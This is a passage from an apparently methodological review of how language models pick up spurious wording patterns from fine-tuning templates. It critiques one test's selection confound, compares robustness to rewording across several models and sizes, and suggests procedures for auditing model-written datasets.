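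It's also unclear whether the answers across areas were mistakes. One model answered "Spain" when given "Catalonia" in the country sentence, and "province" when given it in the sentence that had always been used to ask what kind of thing something is. The test counts "province" as wrong, but it's a reasonable answer to the question that the sentence stood for in training. Since the vague wording gave no other clue about which fact to supply, even a model that had learned the training task perfectly would lose points. The experiment does show that the models linked each sentence form to an area, but the form, like "What is the name", indicates only what kind of answer to give.

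### A procedure for finished models

Shaib and colleagues also propose a test for models whose fine-tuning nobody outside the company can repeat:

1. Take the templates from a dataset that the model has probably trained on. They used FlanV2, which turns older datasets into instructions by means of fixed templates.
2. Combine each input with every template in its exact wording, and write the four other versions.
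3. Call a combination "within area" if the model answers the exact wording correctly, and "across areas" if it doesn't. Drop inputs that the model gets right with every template.
4. Compare the two groups' scores on the other four wordings.

The test used Sentiment140, where the task is to judge the sentiment of tweets, and E-SNLI, a version of SNLI. Each table cell gives the score within an area, followed by the score across areas.

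| Model | Tweets, synonym | Tweets, antonym | E-SNLI, synonym | E-SNLI, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.46 / 0.33 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.35 / 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.50 / 0.14 | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.89 / 0.72 |

The third step has a serious problem, because it sorts the questions by whether the same model can answer them. Suppose half the questions are easy and the model gets them right 90% of the time in any wording, while the other half are hard and it gets them right 30% of the time. Of the questions it answers correctly in the exact wording, 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75% are easy. Of those it gets wrong, only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5% are easy. On new wordings, it will therefore score

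within: 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75%

across: 0.125 × 90 + 0.875 × 30 = 37.5%

That is a gap of 37.5 points even though the wording has no effect. OLMo-2's gap on tweets with synonyms was 37 points. Dropping the inputs that a model always gets right probably reduces the problem but can't remove it.

The results also don't match what Shaib and colleagues expect from a model that has learned a template, which is high scores on both antonyms and nonsense within an area. On tweets, OLMo-2 scored 0.46 on antonyms and 0.15 on nonsense, which looks more like reliance on particular words. GPT-4o did twice as well on E-SNLI's antonyms as on its synonyms, which fits none of their explanations.

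They interpret Llama 4's nearly equal scores on E-SNLI as a sign of memorization. But a model that understands the task would also score equally on synonyms, and Llama 4's antonym and nonsense scores are weak evidence of memorization because the prompt still contains the text to classify. When asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", GPT-4o mini named the attitude the tweet did have. A person might also assume the "not" was a mistake.

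Some of the groups are probably very small. Llama 4's four scores on tweets within an area are all multiples of one sixth, and its scores across areas are all multiples of one ninth, so these groups may have had only 6 and 9 items. GPT-4o's scores are consistent with groups of 16 and 14 items. With groups that small, its drop of 0.33 on synonyms would have a margin of error of about ±0.34.

Shaib and colleagues call their results for Llama 4 and GPT-4o speculative because they can't confirm that either model trained on FlanV2. OLMo-2's training data are public, so researchers can use a better method to sort the items. They can treat a task's own FlanV2 templates as pattern-bearing and other tasks' templates as pattern-free, without looking at the model's answers.

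### Newer models on reworded questions

Shaib and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026) tested at least one on 300 counting problems, each presented in stiff template wording and as a natural rewrite with the same answer.

| Model | Template | Rewrite | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.4% | 79.6% | 72.5% |
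| GPT-5.1 | 82.3% | 80.3% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (thinking) | 87.4% | 89.3% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.6% | 94.6% | 91.8% |

The averages hardly differ between wordings, but DeepSeek got about 8% of the problems right in the template version and wrong in the rewrite. Some of these errors would occur without the rewrite, because a model that solves a problem only some of the time may get it wrong after any small change. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, DeepSeek would get both right only 64% of the time. A third version with a trivial change, such as different names for the objects, would show how much of the inconsistency comes from the wording.

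Other rewordings lower accuracy more. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling the statements in a problem changed GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, but fully rewriting them lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9.1 points and GPT-5's by another 11.2. The rewrites include converse phrasing, such as "B is behind A" for "A is in front of B", which may add a step to the reasoning.

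*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored at least 60 points lower on questions beginning "Does it not follow that" than on other negative forms. This phrasing is ambiguous in ordinary English and often invites a "yes", so the models may have misread the questions rather than failed at the logic.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 about the same sum in dozens of ways, 20 times each. The model always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The two questions are equally hard, so difficulty doesn't explain the different answers.

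Murray and colleagues traced similar behavior in Tülu 3 to the model's fine-tuning data, which are public. The data include information-extraction tasks with headings such as "Context:" and requests for a yes-or-no answer. When the researchers rewrote 1,500 unrelated reasoning questions in this style, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, the comparison model, showed little change on the same questions, so the new style probably didn't make them harder. Tülu 3 had learned to answer briefly whenever it saw this style, and often skipped reasoning steps it needed.

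They also changed the training data to test the cause. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples correct a false assumption, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. After training on them, the model wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing these examples made such denials less common, and so did adding examples with true assumptions, which is equivalent to adding pattern-free data.

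Training on a single template doesn't always cause trouble. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained 12 models to produce random numbers from a specified distribution, always with the same prompt wording, and the improvement survived every rewording tested. This may be because wording that never varies can't help a model tell tasks apart, as with "how many" in DROP's pattern-only training. In Tülu 3's data, by contrast, the style did distinguish the extraction tasks from the rest. Whether the wording distinguishes tasks can't be the only factor, since the small models in *VWEN* (2026) learned several Vietnamese paraphrasing tasks and still lost at most 0.06 on instructions worded in new ways.

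How long a model trains matters too. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, compared the same 8-billion-parameter model after 3 and 10 passes through its math training data. The longer training raised the GSM8K score from 75.6 to 76.4 but lowered the average on six other test sets by 2.1 points. When a harmless introductory sentence was added to each GSM8K question, the model scored 1.7 points lower after 10 passes than after 3. These losses are small, but they don't show up in the standard GSM8K score.

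### Does size protect a model?

The 2022 comparison between base and large models involved fewer than a billion parameters and depended mostly on two datasets. Shaib and colleagues conclude from their much larger models that size gives no protection. Their own table gives two different answers, depending on what one measures:

| OLMo-2 Instruct | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop from exact wording to another area's sentence | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
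| Drop from exact wording to a paraphrase, same area | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The first row shows no benefit from size. The second row is closer to the split test because it compares familiar and new wordings of the same question. In that row, the drop shrinks to a quarter with size, and in the base versions it shrinks from 0.44 to 0.13. So the larger models were better at recognizing a familiar request in new words, but just as likely to link a sentence form to a subject area.

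Other results also show that size doesn't stop a model from learning an accidental pattern. Murray and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. The smallest followed the patterns most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters had accuracies of 33.8%, 33.4% and 31.4% after supervised fine-tuning on an instruction-following task with a strong spurious feature.

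A more capable model can even lose more when the test changes. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained two classifiers to separate real news from fake in a collection where the two kinds came from different publishers. The small neural model DistilBERT beat a simple word-counting model on the usual test. When the topics changed, DistilBERT lost 12.9 points of average precision (a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones), while the simpler model lost 5.2. The two models differ in much more than size, so this shows only that a better score on the usual test need not mean a more robust model.

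GPT-5.5's consistency on the counting problems is more encouraging, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of it comes from size and how much from training. The researchers also hadn't trained the model on those templates. To test the effect of size fairly, researchers would give models of different sizes from one family the same pattern-only training and compare how much each model's gap changes.

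### Datasets written by language models

*Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) describes how a language model is usually given a task description and some existing items, then writes new items like them to make a dataset. These seed examples serve the same purpose for the model as instruction examples do for people.

Language models often repeat phrases. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that "once upon a time" appears in 59% of TinyStories, a collection of model-written children's stories. That is about the share of Quoref questions that ask "What is the name". In the newer SimpleStories, the most common four-word phrase appears in only 7.5% of stories. *Under the Surface* (2024) notes that model-written instruction datasets often mirror the style of the model that produced them.

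This doesn't show that the models copied their prompts, because they might have used the same phrases without any examples. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026), a study of conversations, comes closer to separating copying from the models' usual phrasing. It reports that instruction-tuned models' replies shared more sentence structure with the previous turn than people's replies did, but the models' replies also overlapped heavily with unrelated turns. Replacing an unrelated turn with the actual previous turn increased the overlap less for these models than for their base versions. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from structures the models use everywhere. There is less evidence that models copy seed examples when writing datasets than there is for crowdworkers.

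Dataset creators treat copying as a risk. *S³-R1* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write new search questions from a randomly varied set of examples. The researchers instructed the model to depart from the original question for each set of documents, and they removed new questions that were too similar to the original. This prevents near-copies of individual questions, but hundreds of new questions could still open in the same way, even if each differs from its original. A survey, *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation* (2024), cites an argument that choosing examples at random from a seed pool produces data that lack variety. As with the rotating examples for crowdworkers, the pool itself presumably has to be varied.

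Human and model data have also become harder to tell apart. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) cites an estimate that 33–46% of the crowdworkers in one study used language models on the task. According to research cited in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), using these models makes different authors' texts more alike. A recent crowdsourced dataset may therefore contain patterns from both the workers' instructions and a model.

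For model-written data, researchers could make the split like this:

1. **Save the prompt with every item**, including the examples it contained.
2. **Search the examples, then the generated items, for repeated wording.** Repeat the search with parts of speech, to catch sentence structures that recur with different words.
3. **Generate a second set from the same passages without the examples.** This gives the comparison rate that is missing for most crowdsourced datasets. It is much easier to get than with people, because a model without memory of earlier sessions starts fresh each time.
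4. **Run separate split tests for the two kinds of pattern.** One uses wording that the examples made more common, and the other uses wording that the generator favors anyway.
5. **Add pattern-free test questions from people or a different model.** Questions from the same generator will share its other habits, even without the dominant pattern.
6. **Keep questions that came from the same examples together**, either all in the training set or all in the test set, and resample them as a group when computing error bars.

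It's best not to test a model from the same family as the generator. Such a model may score higher on the generated questions because they resemble its own output, and that advantage could be larger on one part of the test set than on the other.
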